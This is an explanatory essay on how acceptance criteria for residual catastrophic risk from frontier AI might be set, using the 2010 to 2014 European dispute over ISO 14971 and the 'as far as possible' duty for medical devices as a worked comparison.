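# Acceptance Criteria for the Residual Catastrophic Risk of Frontier AI

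## What residual risk is and what an acceptance criterion must settle

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments and researchers worry that these models could help terrorists obtain biological weapons, help criminals attack power grids and other critical systems, or one day escape human control. To reduce these risks, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and receive, limit who has access, and guard the model's files against theft. None of these safeguards works every time. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with all the chosen safeguards in place. An *acceptance criterion* is a rule, set beforehand, for deciding whether anyone may take that risk.

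The hardest decisions concern *catastrophic risk*, the risk of very large harm from one event. Several US texts, including California's SB 53, set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One airliner crash would reach that threshold, so it is well below the disasters most people picture when they hear "catastrophic". The threshold also includes no probability, which leaves open how likely such a harm may be before a developer has to hold back.

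The rest of the vocabulary is older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two federations of national standards bodies, publish Guide 51 for committees that draft safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and *risk* is the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the device-risk standard that engineers call ISO 14971, contains almost the same definitions.

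A model that can give working instructions for growing a dangerous virus is a hazard even on a disconnected server. Once someone who wants to release the virus can question the model, the public faces a hazardous situation, in engineering terms. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) calculates the probability of harm as P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. As an invented example, if there is a 2% chance per year that such a person gets real help from the model, and a 5% chance that the attempt then causes an outbreak, the probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand per year. Model developers can lower P1 by improving refusals, but they don't control the checks on synthetic DNA orders that lower P2 or the vaccine stocks that lower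 the severity of harm.

Those figures describe residual risk only if they already account for the safeguards. Van Vroonhoven advises device makers not to estimate the theoretical risk of a device without a protection that is integral to its design. That advice makes sense for the cover over a high-voltage part but applies poorly to AI, because users can use prompts to get around a model's refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove them. An AI developer therefore has reason to estimate the risk both with and without the safeguards.

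The definition of *safety* depends on all these terms. The 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects*, defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and ISO 14971 still does. The guide's 2014 edition has "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Under either definition, anyone who calls a model safe has already applied an acceptance criterion, perhaps without noticing. ISO and IEC are also wary of "safe" and "safety" as adjectives because people hear them as a promise of no risk at all, so they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

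### The comparison and the decisions that depend on it

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The acceptance criterion belongs in the planning step, before anyone has a result to defend. In the evaluation step, someone compares the estimated risk with the criterion. In AI, however, "evaluation" usually means a test of what a model can do, and *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests belong to the analysis step. For example, a high score on a virology exam is evidence about risk, but evaluating the risk requires turning that score into a judgement of probability and severity and comparing that judgement with the criterion.

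A device maker who finds the residual risk too high must first look for more safeguards. If careful analysis shows that no further safeguard is practicable, the maker may ask whether the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If they do not, the maker can modify the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. If that fails too, van Vroonhoven writes, the maker has to abandon the device.

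The European Union has a comparable procedure for AI in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues drafted its safety chapter. Developers may sign the Code to help demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories promise to proceed with development, market release or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. Unlike the procedure for device makers, the commitment on acceptance does not let benefits justify a risk that has failed the first test, although a developer could try to write benefits into the criterion itself.

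Signatories must also keep the estimated risk below the limit by a *safety margin*, in case the estimate is wrong. The model may gain abilities after the assessment, testers may have missed some of what it can do, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

A developer has to make the comparison more than once, because a model is developed and released in stages and the residual risk changes at each one. The first decision is whether to continue training. No customer has access at that point, and much of the danger is that someone might steal the model or that it might do harm inside the company's own systems. Internal use comes next, and staff may give the model wider permissions than any customer would get. Ziosi and colleagues note that internal deployment can itself create severe risks. Release through the developer's own service exposes the model to far more people, but the developer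 can still monitor how they use it, tighten the filters or shut it off.

Releasing the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, removes that control. Anyone can then run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard. Its signatories must carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market, with lighter tests at chosen points along the way. A developer who applied the criterion only at market release would already have trained and used the model without a rule for either decision.

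### Four questions

Any acceptance criterion answers four questions, whether or not the people who wrote it say so:

1. Is there a level of risk that is never allowed?
2. When may the developer stop reducing the risk?
3. May cost or benefit count?
4. Who decides?

A company that publishes no upper limit has, in practice, answered no to the first question. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the choice of criterion type can reflect an ethical viewpoint, which affects what counts as acceptable but is rarely made explicit.

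Answering yes to the first question produces a *risk limit*, a combination of probability and harm above which the regulator or company refuses an activity whatever its benefits. Risks below the limit may be of two kinds. In British usage, a risk is *acceptable* if people will live with it and ask for nothing more. It is *tolerable* if they put up with it for some benefit, on condition that someone keeps working to reduce it. British nuclear regulators therefore use two lines. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, those below a much lower line are "broadly acceptable", and those in between are tolerable. ISO/IEC treat the two words as synonyms. The AI texts use both. Signatories of the European code must judge whether risks are "acceptable", while the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 promised to state when severe risks would be "intolerable". Readers therefore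 cannot tell from the word alone whether there is a duty to keep reducing the risk.

A limit also needs a unit. *Individual risk* is the chance that a given person comes to harm over some period, and *societal risk* is the chance that one event harms many people at once. Suppose that a million people live near a plant. In one case each of them runs a separate one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in some small accident. In the other there is a one-in-a-million chance per year of a single explosion that kills all of them. Individual risk is identical in the two cases, and so is the expected toll, one death per year. Yet the first plant kills a person or two in a typical bad year, while the second will probably kill nobody for thousands of years and may then destroy a city. A limit on individual risk cannot separate the two plants, and catastrophic risk from AI resembles the second. (Koessler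 and colleagues use "societal risk" more broadly, for harm to anyone outside the company as opposed to harm to its business.)

Risks must also be judged together. Ten independent risks, each with a probability of 0.1%, give a chance of about 1% that at least one of them happens, so a developer can pass ten separate tests and still run about ten times the risk that any one test allowed. For this reason, device makers must judge the overall residual risk after judging each risk separately. Van Vroonhoven adds the case of a single protective measure that controls two risks. For example, if an AI developer uses one filter against both biological and cyber misuse, a user who defeats it bypasses the protection against both. Signatories of the European Code must likewise find both each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. That overall risk covers only one model, but the public is exposed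 to the combined risk from every developer's models, which the Code does not require signatories to assess.

Standards that otherwise look alike differ on the second question, when to stop. The European device-law duty to reduce risk as far as possible (AFAP) continues until no further reduction is possible, within whatever limits the law allows. The British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) ends when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A risk limit alone lets the developer stop as soon as the estimated risk falls below it, even if the next safeguard would cost almost nothing. Each of these stopping points moves over time, and ISO/IEC call for reviewing the tolerable level when advances in technology or knowledge make further improvements affordable.

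People often confuse cost with benefit when answering the third question. The cost of the next safeguard bears on whether to add it, while the benefit of the whole activity bears on whether to go ahead at all. A rule can consider one and exclude the other. In 1999 ISO/IEC listed both "benefit to the user" and cost effectiveness among the factors that determine tolerable risk, but the corresponding list in the 2014 edition keeps only cost effectiveness of the two. ISO 14971 moved the other way, defining benefit and giving it more attention in its 2019 edition. Standards bodies have evidently not settled the matter despite decades of practice. Koessler and colleagues add that anyone setting a limit for AI must also make a trade-off in how to treat uncertainty about the harms, benefits and costs.

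On the last question, ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by "the current values of society", which does not identify who could approve a decision. ISO's standard for manufacturers is more practical. It specifies no acceptable level of risk but requires the manufacturer to establish objective criteria. Top management sets the policy behind those criteria, taking into account regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. The European code gives AI developers much the same freedom. Signatories write their own criteria, justify them to the EU's AI Office, and describe whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set limits, but encourage companies to start experimenting now. Whether the people exposed to the risk must also consent is a separate and harder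 problem.

### Capability thresholds and risk limits

Most developers have answered the first question with a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, rather than a risk limit. The threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. For the same danger, a risk limit of the kind Koessler and colleagues suggest would cap the percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage.

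A capability threshold describes the hazard, but residual risk also depends on who can reach the model, how many of them mean harm, and how well the safeguards hold. Two models with equal abilities cross the same threshold even if one is available only through a monitored service and anyone can download the other. Developers use capability thresholds anyway because they can test ability far more easily than they can estimate risk. A threshold in training compute, such as the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk, is cruder still. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

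Koessler and colleagues propose using risk limits to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets the risk limit. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rely mainly on it. The limit gives a reason for the threshold and makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing its own results. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a hard limit gives companies an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

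Developers have mostly skipped the first steps. Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2025 and found that their thresholds were only implicitly connected to probability and severity. They could not tell whether tiers in different fields, such as biological weapons and automated AI research, represented equal risk. The European code allows this approach. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities. They may add risk estimates to these tiers, and their estimates of the risk itself may be as loose as "moderate" or "critical". They must also justify how the tiers keep risk acceptable, and this justification would have to connect the tiers to probability and severity. Without that connection, a developer who reports that a model falls below a threshold is describing the model's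 capabilities but not the size of the risk.

### Why compare AI with medical devices

Medical devices are a useful comparison because, under European law, a private company assesses and sells them subject to outside checks, and because the people who apply that law have tried several answers to the four questions. Between 2010 and 2014, regulators, manufacturers and inspectors disagreed openly about whether a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk because of cost, or because the benefits already outweighed the risk. AI developers now face the same choice with less experience. The main difference is that a patient who bears the risk of a pacemaker usually also gets its benefit, and can discuss both with a doctor beforehand, whereas someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start may never have used the model.

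## The European dispute over medical device risk, 2010 to 2014

The dispute began with a gap between a European law and the standard that manufacturers used to show compliance with it. The law was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993). It governed most devices except laboratory tests and active implants such as pacemakers, which had their own directives. A 2017 regulation has since replaced the 1993 directive. In this type of law, legislators write only general "essential requirements". The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks two private standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, to work out the technical detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the result, it becomes a *harmonised standard*, and national authorities must presume that a device conforming to it meets the essential requirements.

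Manufacturers do not have to use harmonised standards, which the Council called "non-mandatory texts", and may prove compliance some other way. But proving compliance from scratch is slow and expensive, and the presumption shifts the burden of proof to whoever doubts the device. It also simplifies dealings with a *notified body*, a private organisation that a European state designates to check devices against the law. A notified body must take part before a manufacturer can sell any device above the lowest-risk class.

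The presumption protects patients only if the standard is at least as strict as the law. If it is laxer, a company can sell a device that the law forbids, and the authorities must start by assuming that the device is legal. Under the directive, a member state or the Commission can object to the standard, or a state that finds a device dangerous can take it off the market and cite "shortcomings in the standards themselves". Either remedy can hurt a manufacturer who followed the standard in good faith.

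### What the law and the standard required

The Council of the European Communities set out the directive's essential requirements in Annex I, and three of them matter here. Under Requirement 1, any risks must be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and also compatible with a high level of protection of health and safety, so a large benefit is not enough by itself. Under Requirement 2, the manufacturer must follow a fixed order. It must first eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through safe design and construction, then take protective measures "where appropriate" against the risks that remain, with "alarms if necessary", and finally inform users of the residual risks. Under Requirement 6, any undesirable side-effect must be acceptable when weighed against the performance intended.

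Van Vroonhoven notes that the device directives gave little guidance on when a residual risk is acceptable. ISO 14971:2007, the second edition of the device-risk standard, provided a procedure based on the manufacturer's own acceptability criteria, often a grid of probability against severity with some squares marked unacceptable. If a risk already meets the criteria, the manufacturer can skip the risk-control stage. ISO explains that it worded this clause carefully to let users "avoid unnecessary work". If the risk doesn't meet the criteria, the manufacturer uses "one or more" of three options, in order of priority: safer design, protective measures, and information for safety. The manufacturer can stop once the risk meets the criteria.

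Annex D of the standard, which offered guidance rather than requirements, described some risks as negligible, comparable to those of everyday life. For risks between negligible and unacceptable, it suggested reduction to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and it divided practicability into technical and economic parts. A reduction was economically practicable if the manufacturer could make it without turning the device into "an unsound economic proposition". The annex's example of a doubtful measure was duplicating every critical component in a defibrillator. It also warned against using cost to justify unnecessary risk, and advised manufacturers to reduce risks close to the unacceptable level "even at considerable cost".

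ISO left so much open because the standard serves countries with different laws and values, and because it believed that a universal level of acceptable risk would be meaningless across so many kinds of device. It relied instead on the rule that each company's criteria must be "based upon" national or regional regulations. A European manufacturer that took this rule seriously would have written the directive's requirements into its criteria, closing the gap between the standard and the directive. But "based upon" is a loose requirement, and the guidance in Annex D steered manufacturers away from this approach.

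### The objection, the new edition and the reply

In October 2010 a regular review of the 2007 standard ended with a broad majority in favour of keeping it. The Commission formally objected the next month. *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*, in the trade journal RAJ Devices, reported that 11 standards faced objections and that the Commission wanted either the standards changed or companies to stop citing them in their technical files. *Key standards committee takes on European Commission objections to EN/ISO 14971*, in the same journal, reported that the international committee behind ISO 14971 defended its work and asked the Commission to use less damaging tools in future. A commentary in the journal, *The undermining of the EU medtech industry*, accused the Commission of undermining Europe's own regulatory system.

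CEN responded in July 2012 with a new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. It adopted the ISO text "without any modification" and put the changes in a new foreword and three annexes, ZA, ZB and ZC, one for each device directive. These "Annexes Z" set out how far the presumption of conformity extended. According to Annex ZA, which covers Directive 93/42/EEC, a manufacturer who only follows the standard does not entirely meet any of the essential requirements. Annex ZA and Annex ZC, which covers laboratory tests, each list seven "content deviations", places where the standard departs from the relevant directive or might seem to. Annex ZB, which covers active implants, lists four. The British edition, BSI's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2012), contains all three annexes.

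The annexes could not change the law, but inspectors began to use them. BSI, which is both the British standards body and a notified body, announced that its auditors would ask whether manufacturers had reduced risks as much as possible, whether they had carried out a benefit-risk analysis for all risks, and whether they had wrongly counted warnings as reductions in risk.

Notified bodies and industry replied jointly in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), dated 13 October. The working group had 18 members, six from notified bodies and 12 from manufacturers or their trade associations, with none from a government or a patients' organisation. The group mainly objected that a literal duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" has no stopping point, which could keep safe and affordable devices from patients. A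 note on the cover states that the Commission had not accepted the paper, so it was not a formally approved document.

Much of the reply depends on the group's stated assumption that "risk" in the directives means what ISO calls "unacceptable risk". Manufacturers would then have to reduce only unacceptable risks as far as possible, and they would decide which risks those are. The group is right that the directives are older than the modern vocabulary and use "risk" loosely, sometimes to mean a hazard, but this does not show that the legislators meant only unacceptable risks. Under the group's reading, Requirement 1 would require any unacceptable risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits, which is a strange requirement at best.

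### Small risks and the manufacturer's own criteria

The first deviation concerns negligible risks, which the 2007 standard let manufacturers discard. Annex ZA requires manufacturers to reduce every risk, whatever its size, and to weigh all the risks together against the benefit. The wording of Requirement 2 favours the Commission, because it makes no exception for small risks. Small risks also add up. If a device has 200 hazards and each seriously injures someone once in a million uses, together they do so about once in 5,000 uses. The 2007 standard did require manufacturers to judge the overall residual risk, but its guidance described negligible risks as so low that there was "no need to consider them".

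The consensus paper responds that the manufacturer must identify each known or foreseeable hazard, estimate the risk, and put the results in the risk management file. This prevents small risks from being forgotten but does not reduce them. The group's position is stronger on practical grounds, because engineers who work on the two-hundredth hazard have less time for the first, and every added part can itself fail. Under ISO's guidance, risks near the negligible region may need further reduction only if it is easy. This seems sensible, provided that the small risks still count towards the total.

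The second deviation is about who decides which risks are acceptable. Annex ZA forbids manufacturers to apply their own criteria before they have applied Requirements 1 and 2. By then the criteria make almost no difference, because the manufacturer has already reduced every risk as far as possible and weighed the total against the benefits. Here too the Commission has the better legal argument. Requirement 1 contains its own test of acceptability and does not mention a grid drawn up by the manufacturer. If authorities had presumed compliance from a standard that let each company choose its criteria, companies would in effect have chosen how strict the law was.

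In practice, manufacturers still needed to know when they had done enough, and Annex ZA gave them little help. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group offered a test in two stages. The manufacturer first considers whether death or a serious deterioration of health is unlikely. If it is unlikely, "the risk shall be considered acceptable". Otherwise the manufacturer must reduce the risk to an end-point, and the group gave four examples:

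1. The manufacturer has applied the safeguards in harmonised standards for that kind of device. The group preferred this end-point.
2. Where no harmonised standards exist, it has followed other recognised national or international standards or publications.
3. Where those are missing too, it has assessed the best means of reducing the risk and judged the result against criteria drawn from historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
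4. Further safeguards would not improve safety.

If the manufacturer cannot reach an acceptable level, it must show that the medical benefit outweighs the residual risk.

The end-points are the most useful part of the paper. The first two rest on a published document that an auditor can check, and the stopping point can become stricter as committees revise their standards. The end-points work less well for new technology, because where no committee has yet agreed on adequate safeguards, as for many of the dangers of frontier AI, the third leaves the decision to the company.

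The first stage of the test is much weaker. The group aligned it with Article 10 of the directive, which covers incident reporting after a device is on the market, and gave no figure for "unlikely". A 1% annual chance of killing a patient is unlikely in ordinary usage, so a literal reading of the paper would not require reducing that risk. The same test would let an AI developer accept almost any catastrophic risk, since a catastrophe is usually improbable in any given year. More severe harms should have to be less probable to pass, and even the simplest of ISO's grids reflected this.

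### Whether cost may count

The third deviation drew the most direct legal challenge. According to Annex ZA, "as far as possible" (AFAP) excludes economic considerations, and neither manufacturers nor notified bodies may use ALARP to introduce them. In *14971 and afap*, a discussion on a forum for regulatory specialists, a trainer describes ALARP as having a technical and an economic part, and AFAP as having only the technical part. A manufacturer could therefore still reject a safeguard that would stop the device from working.

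The phrase about economic considerations does not appear in the essential requirements, and it contradicts the recitals, the opening paragraphs in which the Council of the European Communities gave its reasons. Under one recital, any reference to "reducing" risk must be interpreted so as to take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. The consensus paper quotes this recital and notes that it has been in the directive since its first publication. Another recital, which the paper does not quote, also supports its case by calling for the essential requirements to be applied "with discretion", again with technology and economics in mind. A recital cannot override a legal requirement, but it can guide how people read one, and the first recital interprets the disputed word. The notified bodies and manufacturers therefore have the better legal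 argument on this point, although the recital lets cost count only where the level of protection stays high.

Their practical argument was that a device made safe without regard to cost might become too expensive for many patients, who would then lose the treatment. ISO's guidance had already limited this argument by counting cost and availability only to the extent that they affect human health. Under that limit, a manufacturer could object to a safeguard because it would price patients out of treatment, but not merely because it would reduce profit. The consensus paper blurs this distinction. It says that manufacturers "must not" trade safety off against "business perspectives", but also that economic considerations will always be relevant, and it asks manufacturers only to document their criteria for stopping. An auditor could confirm that a criterion existed without learning whether it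 was sound. The group understood the Commission to fear that economics would override safety, and the group's recommendation does little to address that fear.

The affordability argument is weaker for AI because the customers who save money when a developer drops a safeguard are often not the people exposed to the risk.

### Benefits, safeguards and warnings

The fourth deviation concerns when a manufacturer must weigh benefits against risks. The 2007 standard required this only for risks that failed the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria. Annex ZA requires this analysis in every case, both for each individual risk and for all risks combined. The Commission is right about the combined analysis, because Requirement 1 makes no exception for devices that meet the manufacturer's criteria. The consensus paper agrees and calls for an overall analysis "in any case".

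The demand for an analysis of each risk has weaker support. Requirement 6 covers only undesirable side-effects, which are some of a device's risks, and Annex ZC, which does not rely on a rule about side-effects, calls only for the overall analysis. Analysing each risk separately would also achieve little, because almost any single risk looks small beside the whole benefit of a life-saving device and would pass even if the risks together outweighed that benefit. The consensus paper calls for individual analyses only where a risk remains unacceptable and the manufacturer cannot reduce it further, which is a reasonable compromise.

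The fifth deviation is about how many safeguards a manufacturer must use. The 2007 standard required "one or more" of the three control options, so a manufacturer could stop at the first one that made the risk acceptable. Annex ZA requires all of them, unless an additional one would not improve safety. The consensus paper requires the manufacturer only to consider every appropriate measure and document the options in order of priority, and allows it to stop once the risk reaches one of the end-points.

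Neither reading fits the directive well. Requirement 2 tells manufacturers to apply the principles in order and does not let them stop at a risk level they have chosen. But it requires protective measures only "where appropriate" and alarms only "if necessary", and Annex ZA drops both qualifications. The fairest reading is probably that a manufacturer must add a protective measure if a significant risk remains after design and the measure would reduce it. The Commission's position also has a practical merit, because a second safeguard that works in a different way can still protect against harm if the first fails. A manufacturer who stops at the first must have judged its effectiveness correctly. Some additional measures do not help, and ISO gives the example of multiple alarms that create confusion. Annex ZA's exception for measures that do not improve safety would cover that case.

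The sixth deviation is minor. ISO used the term "inherent safety by design" without defining it, while the directive refers to inherently safe design *and construction*. Under Annex ZA, manufacturers must follow the directive because its wording is more precise. The consensus paper agrees that the first option should include both design and construction whenever possible, and considers the point irrelevant to checking compliance.

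The seventh is about warnings and instructions. ISO counted information for safety as a way of controlling risk. Annex ZA says manufacturers may not claim any risk reduction for it, because the directive requires them to inform users about the risks that remain, and so the information cannot reduce those risks further. The consensus paper lets manufacturers count the effect of an instruction that can prevent a failure, such as to replace the battery every month, but not of a statement that only discloses a residual risk, such as that a pump sometimes fails.

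The distinction is sound, and the consensus paper has the better argument, because the directive separately requires information for safe use. Annex ZA still addresses a real problem, since manufacturers may be tempted to add a label instead of redesigning the device, which costs far more. The paper's best safeguard against this is its requirement that auditors check whether the manufacturer has shown that the information is effective. Instructions also depend on users who want to be safe, so a usage policy that forbids building weapons with an AI model should not count as reducing the risk from someone who intends to build one.

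### An infusion pump under three readings

ISO describes a hazard in which a patient carrying a static charge touches an insulin pump. The discharge disables both the pump and its alarms, and the patient does not notice that the insulin has stopped. The harm can range from minor organ damage to coma and death.

Suppose 100,000 patients use such a pump and, with no further safeguards, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of serious harm from this failure. (All figures in this example are invented.) The manufacturer could add three safeguards. Shielding the electronics costs €5 per pump and cuts the risk to 1 in 100,000. A separate alarm with its own power supply costs €60 and cuts it further, to 1 in 1,000,000. An instruction to check blood sugar at bedtime costs almost nothing and halves whatever risk is left. The manufacturer's own criterion is 1 in 50,000.

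Under the 2007 standard, the unshielded pump fails the criterion and the shielded one passes. The shield cuts the expected number of patients harmed from 100 a year to one, and the manufacturer can stop there without a benefit-risk analysis. If its policy includes ALARP, it must also consider the separate alarm, which would prevent 0.9 cases a year. Over a four-year life, the alarm would prevent 3.6 cases for €6 million, or about €1.7 million per case. The standard sets no maximum cost per case, so the company decides how much is too much.

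Under Annex ZA, the manufacturer fits the shielding and the alarm whatever they cost. It adds the instruction but claims no risk reduction from it, so the estimate stays at 1 in 1,000,000, or one case every ten years. It then weighs this risk, and all the pump's risks together, against the benefits. It could leave out the alarm only if the alarm did not improve safety, for example because patients in trials confused it with the pump's routine beeps. A backup pump inside the same case might lower the risk a little more, and the manufacturer could not reject it because of its cost.

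Under the consensus paper, the outcome depends on an auditor's judgement and a harmonised standard, both of which may be outside the manufacturer's control. If the auditor accepts that a 1 in 1,000 chance is "unlikely", the manufacturer need not add any of the three safeguards. Otherwise, it looks for a harmonised standard on infusion pumps. If that standard calls for shielding and a separate alarm, the manufacturer adds both. If it calls only for shielding, the manufacturer can stop at 1 in 100,000, and can claim 1 in 200,000 if it can show that patients follow the instruction. It must still carry out the overall benefit-risk analysis, but not a separate one for this risk.

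The same pump shows when the affordability argument holds. Suppose the alarm raises the price enough that 5,000 patients go back to injections, which expose each of them to an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm per year. That adds five cases a year, while the alarm prevents fewer than one a year among the patients who keep their pumps. Annex ZA would then leave patients as a group worse off. If the manufacturer absorbs the €60 and nobody loses a pump, the alarm prevents about nine cases every ten years, and the company could have left it out under the 2007 standard.

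## What "as far as possible" can mean as a legal duty

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which replaced the 1993 directive and has applied since May 2021, still requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible (AFAP), but it also defines the duty. That definition is one of four readings of the disputed phrase, and each lets a manufacturer stop reducing risk at a different point.

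### Four readings

One example in ISO's guidance is an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current that can also burn the patient. On a literal reading of AFAP, the manufacturer may stop reducing risk only when it can do nothing more. A weaker current causes fewer burns, so the manufacturer would have to keep lowering it until the unit no longer cut. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) makes the same point about speed limits, since cars limited to five kilometres per hour would hurt few people but be of little use. Annex ZA of the 2012 device standard came close to the literal reading, because it excused manufacturers only from measures that would not improve safety.

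The *technical* reading excludes cost and considers only what engineers can do with a unit that still cuts. It doesn't specify when a measure must be feasible, or for whom. A sensor that detects early burns may be infeasible this year but feasible after three years of research, or feasible only for the largest manufacturer. A strict official could tell the company to wait for better technology, while a lenient one could accept whatever the company can build.

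*State of the art* answers both questions. In a draft request for AI standards that Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, the European Commission defined it as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", which need not include research that is still experimental. The maker of the electrosurgical unit would compare its product with current standards and with good units already on sale. Assessors of medical devices now accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. This gives auditors something to check, but it also makes cost relevant again, because a measure that every manufacturer finds too expensive never becomes normal practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino find the definition almost circular, since it is unclear whether standards must follow the state of the art or determine it.

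The fourth reading comes from Section 2 of Annex I to the 2017 regulation, which defines AFAP as reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". On this reading, the manufacturer must keep lowering the current as long as the unit still cuts well, and may stop when a weaker current would cause patients more harm through failed surgery than it would prevent in burns.

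### What the 2017 definition settled

Notified bodies and manufacturers had complained that AFAP had no stopping point. The definition supplied one, and because it is in the law itself, a company cannot override it with its own risk grid. The definition also means that AFAP does not require a manufacturer to abandon a useful device, as a literal reading would, because that would eliminate the benefit along with the risk.

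Assessors have to judge the balance of benefit and risk as a whole, because treating the "ratio" as arithmetic can give the wrong answer. Suppose a device's benefit scored 100 and its risk scored 10, in the same units. A design change that cut the benefit to 60 and the risk to 5 would improve the ratio from 10 to 12, so a strict reader would require it, even though patients would lose 40 units of benefit to avoid 5 units of risk.

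It is still unclear whether cost can end the duty. The definition names one consideration that can end it, which suggests that no other can. But under Sections 1 and 4 of Annex I, manufacturers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which already reflects what the industry is willing to pay for.

The earlier argument about affordability doesn't fit the definition easily either. Suppose again that a more expensive alarm leads 5,000 of an insulin pump's 100,000 users to give up the pump. Its total benefit and total risk both fall by about 5%, so the ratio between them hardly changes. To capture the loss, the assessor must also count what happens to those 5,000 patients. ISO's definition of benefit allows this because it includes a positive impact on public health, but it doesn't include the manufacturer's profit.

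Annex I also sets a second test besides AFAP. Under Section 8, manufacturers must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient or user. A manufacturer can therefore reduce risks as far as possible and still not be allowed to sell the device.

Section 9 deals with products that work like medical devices but have no medical purpose. The implementing rules that Lexploria reproduces include one such group, equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. These products have no medical benefit to weigh against their risks, so the legislators instead required them to present no risk at all, or no more than "the maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. This requirement has the form of a risk limit but does not give a number.

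The trade association Pharma Deutschland (2022) circulated a draft of detailed rules for these products that also changed when manufacturers could stop reducing risk under AFAP. They would have to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the overall residual risk", so they could stop only where another safeguard would add more risk than it removed. This rule fits frontier AI better than the rule for ordinary devices does, because many of the people an AI model puts at risk get no benefit from it that could offset their risk.

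### How the device standard followed

The third edition of ISO 14971, published in December 2019, doesn't define "as far as possible" (AFAP). Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains that if local law requires AFAP or "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a company must write it into its criteria for acceptable risk, with guidance on how far to reduce each risk. A technical solution in an international standard or a limit in local regulations can set the end point for that reduction. Where neither exists, the company may use a chart of probability against severity, but van Vroonhoven stresses that a chart alone is not a criterion.

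Under the new edition, companies must also weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits in every case, as the Commission had wanted. The companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971:2020, helps companies write their criteria and the policy behind them.

Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, concluded that it no longer deviated in content from the 2017 regulation. That is true, but partly because the standard requires manufacturers to follow local law, so it can hardly conflict with that law. Manufacturers still have to work out what "possible" means in the law.

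Experts were slower to agree on the five new Annexes Z in the final draft. The consultant Eamonn Hoxey writes in BSI's *Relationship between the revised risk management standard and European regulatory requirements* that comments from an independent review were taking time to resolve. The standards bodies did not want the European edition to come out a year after the international one, so they published it without the annexes and planned to add them later.

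They did so with amendment A11:2021 to the European edition of ISO 14971, which CEN approved in October 2021. The 2012 annexes had listed deviations, but the new Annex ZA sets a general condition that the manufacturer's policy must ensure that its criteria comply with the regulation. A note lists seven wordings of the duty, from "reduced as far as possible" to "minimized", and tells manufacturers to follow whichever one the relevant requirement uses. The 2012 annex had been firm about cost, but this note does not mention it.

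The current revision of the device regulations will probably not settle what "as far as possible" means. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) aims to simplify the regulations, after an evaluation found compliance costs high and often disproportionate. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) would amend parts of Annex I on particles, human and animal tissue, IT security and labelling. They would leave the definition in Section 2 unchanged, and the new text on particles repeats the words "reduce as far as possible".

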